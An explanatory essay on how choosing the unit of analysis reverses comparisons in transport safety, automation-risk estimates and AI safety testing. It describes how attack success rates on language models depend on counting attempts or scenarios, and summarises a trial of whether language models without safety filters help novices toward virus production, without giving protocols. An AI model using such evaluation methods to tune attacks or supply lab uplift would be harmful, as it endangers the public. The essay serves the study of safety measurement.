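# How the choice of unit of analysis changes conclusions in AI safety measurement

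## What a unit of analysis is and how changing it can reverse a comparison

A safety figure is nearly always a rate, such as deaths per kilometre, accidents per flight or harmful answers per thousand questions. The unit of analysis is whatever follows the "per", and someone has to choose it. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems count failures per attempt, per task, per conversation, per model or per user. Two testers can use the same records but different units, and disagree about which of two systems is safer. Economists faced this problem before AI testers did. One study rated whole occupations and put 47% of jobs at high risk of automation, while another looked at the tasks within occupations and put the figure at 9%. Transport statisticians have faced the problem for even longer.

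The *unit of observation* is the smallest thing for which someone records a result, such as one attempt to make a model misbehave. The *unit of analysis* is the thing the conclusion is about, such as a whole journey, a model or an occupation. An *aggregation rule* combines many results into one, for instance by averaging them. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the researcher wants to estimate. A *reversal* occurs when changing the unit changes which of two systems looks safer, or whether a protective measure appears to help or harm.

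### Deaths per journey and deaths per kilometre

Hansard (2002), the official record of the British Parliament, has a transport minister's figures for passenger deaths per 100 million journeys in Great Britain for each year from 1998 to 2000. *Safe as houses*, an article in the magazine Plus on the safest way to get from London to Edinburgh, has figures for deaths per kilometre in 1999. The article doesn't label these figures with a country, but it is about travel in the United Kingdom.

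| Mode, 1999 | Deaths per 100 million journeys | Deaths per billion km | Average journey these imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 6 | 0.02 | about 3,000 km |
| Car | 4 | 2.8 | 14 km |
| Rail | 2 | 0.9 | 22 km |
| Walking | 4 | 49 | 0.8 km |
| Pedal cycle | 16 | 41 | 4 km |
| Motorcycle | 174 | 112 | 16 km |

Flying was one and a half times as deadly as driving per journey, but driving was 140 times as deadly as flying per kilometre. The order of walking and cycling also reverses. Cycling was four times as deadly as walking per journey, but walking was slightly more deadly per kilometre. Both reversals happen because deaths per journey equal deaths per kilometre multiplied by kilometres per journey, and journeys differ enormously in length, as the last column shows.

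The reversal between air and car depends on the year, though. Hansard's per-journey figure for air was 0 in 1998, 6 in 1999 and 4 in 2000, while the figure for cars stayed at 4. Averaged over the three years, flying comes out a little below driving even per journey. Walking and cycling are a stronger example. Robins's *How dangerous is cycling?* cites a ten-year average for 1996 to 2005 of 3.7 deaths per 100 million journeys on foot and 13 by bicycle. Per kilometre, walking had the higher death rate in 2008, with 31 deaths per billion kilometres compared with 24 for cycling.

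Neither denominator is wrong, but there is evidence about which one suits which mode of travel. The statistician Arnold Barnett compared nine measures of air safety and argues in *Measure for measure* (2007) that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight hardly depends on the flight's length. Fifteen scheduled US domestic jet flights ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, and only one of the planes was cruising when the emergency arose. So a trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as the nonstop flight, although the distance is practically the same. Perkins, reporting on an American comparison of flying and driving, wrote that the risk on a highway is almost even along the whole trip. Statisticians call the probability of failing at a given step, given no earlier failure, the *hazard*. It is roughly constant on the road but peaks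 near the start and end of a flight.

This lets us compare driving from London to Edinburgh with flying. The drive is about 650 km, so at 2.8 deaths per billion kilometres it carried a risk of roughly 1.8 in a million in 1999. One flight, at 6 deaths per 100 million journeys, carried a risk of 0.06 in a million. Driving was therefore about 30 times as dangerous, and any drive longer than about 21 km was riskier than a flight. These figures are rough because they average over all roads and all flights. The right estimand here is the risk of dying on this particular trip, and estimating it meant using the per-journey figure for flying and the per-kilometre figure for driving.

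The choice of numerator matters as much as the choice of denominator. Barnett notes that accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed more than half of the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Anyone counting all accidents would have concluded that flying was getting more dangerous.

Reports can also reprint figures with the wrong denominator. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Britain's railways current health and safety performance* (2014) has a table of casualties "per billion passenger journeys", with an average of 93 deaths for motorcyclists. The regulator took it from a government table whose unit, according to the Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons*, is a billion kilometres. The per-kilometre averages that the Department for Transport (2014) published for nearly the same years are almost identical,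 including 89 for motorcyclists. The regulator very probably printed per-kilometre figures under the wrong heading. The error is large, since the per-journey average that Robins cites for motorcycling, from a slightly earlier decade, works out at 1,530 deaths per billion journeys.

### How testers measure AI systems

The AI systems discussed here are mostly built on language models, which produce text in reply to text. The most common way to test one is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators often report a single number, the share of correct outputs. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two estimands, or quantities that this number may be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions like them.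 Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. The same answers can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In a safety test, the tester usually tries to make the model do something it should refuse, and a judge, either a person or another program, decides whether the attempt worked. The results are usually summarized as an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but published rates are shares of attack goals met, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. The two quantities can be distinguished as an *attempt-level rate*, which is successful attempts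 divided by all attempts, and a *scenario-level rate*, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Many tests now evaluate agents, which are models that can act on a user's behalf, for example by running programs or sending email. A *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, instructions or helper models. A *step* is one action by the agent, and an *episode* is the whole run from receiving the task to the end. An agent that reads web pages or messages may encounter a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in them to make the agent act against its user.

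Users usually interact with a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its scaffold, its system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), filters, and fallback models that take over some requests. When developers release a model, they report their tests in a *system card*. Anyone comparing two system cards has to check, for each figure, whether the developer counted attempts, scenarios or episodes, and whether the test covered the model alone or the deployed system.

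Safety tests are also difficult because the failures people fear most are usually rare. Aviation has the same problem. Parallel Parliament reproduces British figures showing 0.0 air deaths per billion passenger kilometres in every year from 2011 to 2021. A year without deaths does not mean zero risk, as the mathematician Mihhail Berezovski explained to reporters in McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk*, and a single crash can shift the data a great deal. Similarly, a tester who sees an AI model make no failures in 1,000 independent attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If users send that model a million similar requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. Testers respond by attacking the model deliberately, repeating attempts, or counting a whole scenario as failed after one successful attack. These methods make failures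 easier to see, but they also change what the resulting percentage is a percentage of.

### Five aggregation rules

Most safety figures come from one of five rules, or from several applied in turn.

| Rule | Question | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | How often does it fail on a typical try? | Harmful answers as a share of all attempts |
| Share above a threshold | How many cases are worse than a chosen limit? | Share of scenarios in which more than half of the attempts succeed |
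| At least one | Does it ever fail? | Share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds |
| All | Does every part work? | Share of episodes in which every step was safe |
| Total | How much harm is there altogether? | Harmful answers per day across all users |

A made-up example shows how much results can differ between units of analysis. Two models each face five scenarios, with ten attack attempts per scenario. All ten attempts succeed against Model A in one scenario, and none succeed in the other four. Exactly one attempt per scenario succeeds against Model B.

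B has the lower average failure rate, with 5 failures in 50 attempts (10%) against A's 10 in 50 (20%). B also does better when we count scenarios where more than half of the attempts succeed, since A has one in five and B has none. But A does far better when we count scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds, which happened in 20% of A's scenarios and 100% of B's. The total number of failures also depends on how many attempts each system receives in use, which the test doesn't measure. If B receives three million such attempts a year and A one million, B produces 300,000 failures and A 200,000, although B fails half as often. An engineer would also read the two records differently, because A has one weakness to fix, while B fails occasionally in every scenario.

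The average hides that last difference. *Heterogeneity* is variation in the underlying probability among cases that share one average, and it occurs in ordinary benchmarks. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two question sets, one of word problems about small tables and one on the validity of logical arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated tries at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. A risk of failure concentrated in a few questions can produce the same average as a risk spread over many.

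### Rescaling, changed gaps and reversal

A change of unit can do three different things to a comparison, and people often run them together.

Changing the unit of analysis may only rescale the results, multiplying each by the same number. DNV's *What is the risk of crossing the road?* puts the chance of dying at 1 in 300 million per crossing and 1 in 200,000 per year, which implies about 1,500 crossings a year, or four a day. If everyone crosses equally often, switching between these units doesn't change how people rank by risk, but it can change a decision. If an authority accepts any risk below one in a million, crossing the road is well within the limit when measured per crossing but exceeds it when measured per year, at five in a million. A safety threshold for an AI model is similarly ambiguous unless its unit is stated. A failure in one message out of 100,000 sounds negligible, but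 someone who sends 20 messages a day has about a 7% chance of encountering such a failure within a year.

Changing the unit may also widen or narrow a gap without changing the order. Robins notes that a British cyclist was twelve times as likely to die as a driver per kilometre, but only four times as likely per journey. Driving is safer either way, but the size of the gap might well matter to someone deciding whether to give up cycling. In AI testing, Chouldechova and colleagues found that settings that looked equally safe per attempt differed clearly per request. They put the same 100 harmful requests to versions of the language model Llama 2 under 49 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words, and sampled 49 replies per request at each setting. The average success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded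 at least once rose with the randomness.

Changing the unit of analysis changes which system someone should prefer only if it reverses the comparison. Suppose each large unit is made up of smaller ones, as a journey is made up of kilometres. Let *r* be the risk per small unit and *n* the number of small units in each large one. System A looks safer by the small unit but more dangerous by the large one if *r*(A) < *r*(B) and *r*(A) × *n*(A) > *r*(B) × *n*(B). This happens when *r*(B)/*r*(A) is greater than 1 but less than *n*(A)/*n*(B). In 1999, a kilometre by air was 140 times safer than one by car, but the average flight was about 210 times as long as the average drive, so flying was about 1.5 times as dangerous per journey (210/140).

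The same condition also shows when no reversal is possible. In May 2026 researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found US airline travel to be the safest form of transport on every measure they considered, with one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles. Avgeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* adds that the study found one death per 97 million boardings and a risk per mile by car more than 600 times that of flying. Boeing helps to fund the centre that did the work, though McDowell News reports that the company took no part in the study. Dividing miles per death by boardings per death gives about 940 miles per boarding, so driving could be safer per trip only if the average car journey were shorter than about a mile and a half. The old British comparison reversed because flights were long and flying's advantage per kilometre was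 moderate, whereas in the American data that advantage is too large for the length of the flights to offset.

The at-least-one and threshold rules have no such short formula, because the outcome depends on how each system's failures cluster. In the two-model example, the order flips even though every scenario has ten attempts, so differences in scenario size can't be the cause. Pooling groups of different sizes into one average can also reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

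## Occupations and tasks: why one method found 47% of jobs at risk of automation and another 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the 47% figure for American jobs in 2013. Three years later, a team of economists from Mannheim in Germany arrived at 9%. Both teams calculated the share of jobs with at least a 70% probability of automation, and the Mannheim economists built their probabilities from Frey and Osborne's. But Frey and Osborne gave one probability to each occupation, while the Mannheim economists gave one to each worker's job. Neither figure is a count of tasks, although people often describe the disagreement as one between counting occupations and counting tasks. The change of unit explains only part of the gap.

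### One probability for each occupation

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. They matched it to employment statistics, which left them with 702 occupations and about 138 million workers. Their method then had four steps:

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.
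2. They described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings of things that computers found hard. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others).
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from examples, on the 70 labelled occupations. They then used it to calculate a probability of automation for all 702.
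4. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 0.7, and counted everyone who worked in it.

The classifier estimates a hidden score *f* for each occupation from its nine ratings. It assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, but it doesn't force the relation to be a straight line. The probability is then *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of 3 gives 0.95. If *N* is the number of workers in an occupation, then

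share at risk = (sum of *N* over occupations with *p* ≥ 0.7) / (sum of *N* over all occupations).

Jobs at high risk (above 0.7) made up 47% of US employment, with another 19% at medium risk (between 0.3 and 0.7) and 33% at low risk. Frey and Osborne meant that automating the high-risk jobs could become technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to forecast how many jobs would disappear.

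Frey and Osborne's estimate uses two of the aggregation rules from the previous section. The experts applied the "all" rule, labelling an occupation as automatable only if every task in it was. Frey and Osborne then used the threshold rule to turn probabilities into a headcount. Everyone in an occupation had the same probability. For bookkeeping clerks it was 0.98, so every bookkeeping clerk in the country counted as high risk. Frey and Osborne acknowledged in the paper that their estimates miss any variation within occupations.

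### One probability for each job

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) runs. Participants answer questions about what they do at work, including how much time they spend selling, advising or working with their hands.

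The economists wanted to learn how a worker's tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The survey data available to them recorded occupations only in broad groups, each containing several of Frey and Osborne's occupations, so each American worker in the survey started with several possible probabilities. The economists fitted a regression that predicts the probability from the worker's answers about tasks, gender, education, income, industry and firm size. They used a fractional regression, which fits values anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels. For each worker, they then gave more weight to the possible probabilities closest to the prediction, fitted the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled.

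The result is a predicted probability of automation for each person's job. Only 9% of American jobs had a probability of 0.7 or higher. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and her colleagues illustrate the difference with two occupations to which Frey and Osborne gave very high probabilities of automation. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose probability of automation was 0.92, only 4% can. These figures show that a single description of bookkeeping leaves out a lot of variation among bookkeepers, though they don't show whether group work protects a job from automation.

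The two teams used different data and statistical models as well as different units, so the change of unit can't be credited with the whole drop from 47% to 9%. *Revisiting the risk of automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) gives a fairer comparison. Other things being equal, the share falls from 38% to 9% once the range of tasks within occupations is taken into account. Policy Network explains that the 38% comes from applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, and that both figures use the 70% threshold. This shrinks the gap from 38 percentage points to 29, so at least nine points of the original gap had nothing to do with differences among workers in the same occupation.

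### How a threshold makes the unit matter

The table below shows a hypothetical occupation with ten jobs. The probabilities average 0.75 in the first row and 0.65 in the second.

| Probabilities of the ten jobs | Average | High-risk jobs, counted by occupation | High-risk jobs, counted by job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.95, six at about 0.62 | 0.75 | 10 | 4 |
| Four at 0.95, six at 0.45 | 0.65 | 0 | 4 |

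Looking at individual jobs cuts the count from ten to four in the first row and raises it from zero to four in the second, so a finer unit doesn't always give a lower figure. Splitting up an occupation can't raise the count if the occupation's average is above the threshold, and can't lower it if the average is below.

The threshold causes all of this. If we added up the probabilities instead, we would expect 7.5 automated jobs in the first case and 6.5 in the second, whichever unit we used. An average over workers doesn't depend on how we group them, as long as we weight each group by its size.

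The share of workers at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off used. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated Frey and Osborne's share with other cut-offs, leaving out the self-employed. They found 64% of workers at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, 48% with 0.7, and 31% with 0.9. The method gives no reason to prefer any one of these cut-offs.

Their figures also make it possible to check how far splitting up occupations could have lowered the total. Suppose that the jobs in an occupation have an average probability *m*, and that a share *s* of them is at or above 0.7. Those jobs can't score more than 1, and the rest score less than 0.7, so *m* can be at most *s* + 0.7(1 − *s*). Rearranging gives

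*s* ≥ (*m* − 0.7)/0.3.

Bookkeeping clerks have an average automation probability of 0.98, so at least 93% of their jobs must be above the threshold, however much the clerks differ. For retail salespeople, it is at least 73%. The same calculation for each band of probabilities in Coelli and Borland's table, assuming every occupation is at the bottom of its band, puts at least 29% of all jobs at high risk.

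So variation around Frey and Osborne's averages can't bring the figure close to 9%. Many high-risk occupations must instead have ended up with a much lower average probability than Frey and Osborne gave them. Coelli and Borland think the difference between the two estimates comes mainly from the survey data, which has only 39 broad occupation groups and a fixed list of tasks, and so blurs real differences between occupations. They argue in a footnote that it doesn't seem to come from variety among workers in the same occupation.

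### The effect of the statistical model

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, separated the effect of the unit of analysis from that of the model by varying one at a time. They asked 35 experts from Austrian companies and machine learning whether technology would take over a significant part of the tasks in common occupations within ten years. They combined the answers with PIAAC data on German workers, whose occupations the survey records in detail, and used the resulting models to predict automation probabilities for about 2,000 Austrian workers.

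Researchers classified 45% of Austrian workers as at high risk of automation when they used a yes-or-no model like Frey and Osborne's, and 12% when they used a fractional model like Arntz and her colleagues'. Both figures are for individual jobs, so the unit can't explain the difference. When the researchers kept the fractional model but gave everyone in an occupation the same typical set of tasks, the share at high risk rose to 20%.

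| Estimate | What gets a probability | Share above the 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, US | Occupations | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, US, occupation-based | Occupations | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues, US, job-based | Individual jobs | 9% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria, yes-or-no model | Individual jobs | 45% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria, fractional model | The typical job in each occupation | 20% |
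| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria, fractional model | Individual jobs | 12% |

In the Austrian data, changing the unit lowered the share by 8 points and changing the model lowered it by 33. Some of the 33 points may come from a difference in training data, because the yes-or-no model used only the 45 occupations where at least three quarters of the experts agreed, while the fractional model used the average opinion on all the occupations they rated. When the researchers included more of the disputed occupations in the yes-or-no model, its results moved towards those of the fractional model.

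The model matters so much because a regression predicts values that are closer together than the real ones when workers' answers explain only part of the difference between jobs. Suppose the average probability is 0.5 and the answers allow the regression to recover half of each job's distance from that average. A job that really belongs at 0.85 then gets a prediction of 0.675, which falls below the 0.7 cutoff, so it isn't counted. Such predictions can be the best available guess for each job and still greatly undercount the jobs above 0.7.

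Frey and Osborne's classifier instead produces probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1. Coelli and Borland attribute this to the type of model combined with a nearly even split in the labels (37 of the 70 occupations were labelled 1). Frey and Osborne had also labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. Lorenz and colleagues found that selecting occupations more strictly in this way raises the high-risk share.

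Lorenz and colleagues prefer the fractional model, and so find the lower shares more plausible, because its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with data it hadn't seen, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes-or-no model. That's some evidence, but the correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the fractional model predicted average opinion and the yes-or-no model predicted clear agreement.

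### What the 9% still takes from the 47%

Arntz and her colleagues fitted their regression to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which came from the 70 labels, and collected no new judgements about what machines can do. Errors in those labels would therefore make the 9% figure wrong too.

Some of these labels are doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019) note that the experts labelled "Accountants and Auditors" as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff, interpreting accounts and giving advice. The experts also assumed that all the necessary data would be available, even though gathering information is an important part of many of the occupations they labelled. Oddly, Frey and Osborne's probabilities are also higher for occupations that need more manual dexterity, which they had named as an obstacle to automation. AI has become far better at office work since 2019, so a label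 that seemed to overstate automation then might seem more accurate now, though for reasons the original experts didn't have.

The 9% figure is also less task-based than its reputation suggests, because nobody scored individual tasks. The regression relates the automation probability of a whole occupation to the tasks its workers do, and then uses those relationships to estimate a probability for each job.

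Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, did score tasks. They showed 156 experts the five most important tasks of various occupations and asked whether existing technology could automate them, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). From 4,599 ratings, they estimated scores for 2,067 kinds of work activity. The average was 2.65, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. When activities were weighted by the number of people doing them, eight times as much work fell between "mostly" and "completely" automatable as between "mostly not" and "not at all".

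This result seems much closer to 47% than to 9%, but it measures something different. A machine that can do most of the work in a job leaves some of it undone. Duckworth and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its activities, weighted by importance. Air traffic controllers scored 2.93, or mostly automatable. Under Frey and Osborne's "all" rule, a single task that a machine can't do would make the job safe. Duckworth and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to combine activities into an occupation's score.

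### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, defended the 47% estimate on several grounds. They first objected to the use of worker characteristics in the Mannheim regression. According to that regression, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, even though the car would replace the driving whoever does it.

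This is a good objection to using the regression for individual predictions, but it probably doesn't explain the low total. In 2018, two OECD researchers, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, made another job-level estimate without demographic variables. They trained their model on the Canadian part of PIAAC, whose detailed occupation codes match Frey and Osborne's better, as Quintini explained in *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019). They put 14% of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, and 10% in the United States, close to the 9% that Frey and Osborne were criticising. Temizel reworked their model in a master's thesis at Delft, *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), and found the same two figures.

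The 14% is also easy to misread, because it counts only jobs with a probability of automation above 70%. IZA World of Labor (2018), in *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported*, presented it as a much smaller threat than the 47%, but Osborne and Frey pointed out that the median job in the same study had a 48% probability of automation. Another 32% of jobs were between 50% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, Nedelkoska and Quintini would have reported 46% of jobs at risk, and Frey and Osborne 64%. The larger figure is 1.4 times the smaller one at that cut-off and more than three times at 70%, though the comparison is rough because the studies cover different countries.

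Osborne and Frey also doubted that workers in the same occupation differ enough to matter. They argued that one truck driver's job is much like another's, and that all drivers will be exposed when autonomous trucks arrive. Later evidence mostly contradicts this. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated a risk for each of more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries from the tasks they reported. Risk varied substantially within every occupation. The standard deviation within occupations was about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than the gap between the average risks of computing professionals (0.40) and computing technicians (0.44). Using more detailed occupation codes didn't reduce the variation. Some of it may come from people describing the same work differently, which a survey like this can't rule out.

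The tasks of workers with the same job title differ even more between countries. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) estimated exposure to AI in 108 countries and found it much lower in poor countries than in rich ones, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. Researchers miss these differences when they apply American probabilities to other countries' occupations. Arntz and her colleagues cite an estimate made this way that put 59% of German jobs at risk of automation, compared with 12% in their own estimate.

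Osborne and Frey have a better argument, which is that if a machine can do a simplified version of a job, employers have a reason to simplify the job. Present differences between workers would then offer little protection in the long run. For example, farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them eventually got tractors.

Their last argument was that their classifier was more accurate than the OECD model. They had trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, a hundred times over, and it scored an AUC of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But AUC only measures how well a classifier ranks automatable occupations above the others. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged and put no occupation above the 0.7 threshold, so a high AUC doesn't show how many jobs belong above it.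 The test also used only occupations that the experts found easy to label.

### Tasks that people give to AI, and tasks that depend on each other

Researchers can now look at what people use AI for instead of relying on experts' guesses about which tasks a machine could do. Anthropic publishes such data in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its AI model, Claude, by the O*NET task they resemble. In the first edition, from February 2025, about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% did in at least three quarters.

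These figures again count the occupations above a threshold, and someone could quote either one as the share of occupations that AI has reached. The data is an improvement because it describes behaviour, but a conversation about a task doesn't show that the AI did it well or that the person asking works in that occupation. The figures also give an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions.

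Even with perfect task data, researchers would still have to decide how to combine the tasks. Most exposure measures average them, which assumes that each task contributes separately. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) drops this assumption. In their model, the quality of the final product is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product, as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

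Suppose a job has ten tasks and machines do nine of them perfectly. Average exposure is 90%, but the value of the product now depends entirely on how well a person does the tenth task, and that person can spend all their time on it. In this model, partly automating a job can raise the worker's pay, and the benefit of automating one task depends on which others the firm has already automated. Adding up tasks one by one can therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace. Coelli and Borland had made the related point that a single true bottleneck is enough to stop automation, and that it's unclear whether Frey and Osborne's classifier, which combines nine ratings, can represent this.

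The order of the tasks may matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer et al., 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which a person can hand several consecutive steps to an AI and check only the final output. Suppose each step takes a person ten minutes and checking an AI's output takes six. Handing over four steps scattered through the day saves 16 minutes, since each needs its own check. If the four steps are consecutive, and the AI usually completes them all without a mistake, a single check is enough and the saving is 34 minutes. AI can therefore save very different amounts of time in two jobs with the same share of automatable tasks.

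These two models describe opposing effects. A remaining bottleneck protects the worker, while a long unbroken chain of steps makes it worth automating even those that a person would do better. Both models imply that you can't predict what will happen to a job from a list of task scores alone, and the same applies to forecasts of when AI will automate AI research.

### What happened to employment

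Researchers can now use a decade of employment data to check whether occupations with high risk scores did worse. The data can't be used to determine whether 47% or 9% was right, because both were estimates of what is technically possible.

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in occupations with a probability above 0.7 and by about 11% in the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of this cutoff, they found a significant relation, with weaker growth in occupations with higher probabilities. But the relation largely disappeared once they accounted for whether an occupation consisted of routine work, which economists were already measuring before 2013.

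The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) is a clearer case of the apparent effect of automation risk depending on whether countries or occupations are compared. It compares Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk estimates with employment from 2012 to 2019. Countries with a higher share of jobs at risk did not have lower employment growth. Among occupations, however, employment grew by only 6% in the riskier half, compared with 18% in the safer half.

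Both findings can be true. Automation may reduce the demand for some kinds of work while making an economy more productive, so that employment grows elsewhere in the same country. A comparison between countries includes those gains, many of which are left out of a comparison between occupations. Food preparation assistants were an exception to the pattern across occupations, with the largest share of jobs at high risk, about 50%, but also the second-fastest employment growth. The average growth rate also depends on the unit. It was 12% when every occupation counted equally and 8.4% when larger occupations counted for more.

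The unit of analysis also matters in studies of generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) uses US payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. An analyst with only the total for each occupation could easily have missed the decline among young workers.

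*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It compared workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that hadn't, and found no significant effect on pay or hours. The two studies cover different countries, so their results may not conflict. They also measure different things. Pay data on employed people reveals little about young people who were never hired, and hiring could fall across an occupation without falling more at the firms that use AI the most.

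## Component tasks and complete projects in tests of dangerous capabilities

People who test whether an AI model could be dangerous face the same choice between tasks and whole projects. Producing a virus, breaking into a company's network and inventing a better way to train AI each involve many separate tasks. An evaluator can score a model on each task, or test whether people using the model complete the whole project. Scoring tasks is cheaper and gives more data, but people mostly worry about completed projects.

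### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models beat experts on several written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether the models help beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models were the leading ones at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

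The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Very few people in either group completed all three.

| What the researchers counted | With language models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
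| People who completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| The same, among regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 |
| Steps that a larger share of the group completed | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Not independent |

The group with language models did slightly worse on the core sequence as a whole but better on four of the five individual tasks, all but molecular cloning. This can happen because the main outcome uses the "all" rule. Help with two tasks makes little difference if the third stays as hard as before, and a small loss on the hardest task can cancel large gains on the others. The participants' chats suggest that cloning may have been the obstacle because the models often recommended the wrong materials for it, though they gave usable instructions for cell culture. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but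 their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's.

The reversal doesn't mean much, though, because two more completions in the group with language models would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish, but the real rates were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

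The top of the main outcome's interval corresponds to about 17% of people finishing with a model's help. The trial is therefore good evidence against the jump to 40% that the researchers had planned for, but only weak evidence against a smaller benefit that could still matter if many people tried.

The task results suggest some help with cell culture, where the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. But the difference is only clearly significant if we leave out people who dropped out or often missed sessions, and the researchers tested several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely. The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within a task come in order. Anyone who reached the fifth had also passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by modelling how far each person got, and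 estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. For a typical task, it gives a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the raw count. The model's ratio is higher because few completions were recorded, and the model supplements them with the better results on individual tasks. Whether AI appears to help or hinder with the whole project therefore depends on whether the analyst uses results from the parts to estimate the whole, although both ranges include no effect.

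Even the main outcome doesn't measure a complete project, because participants did the tasks separately rather than as one workflow and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The AI models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the results don't show how much today's models would help.

### Steps and full takeovers in simulated cyberattacks

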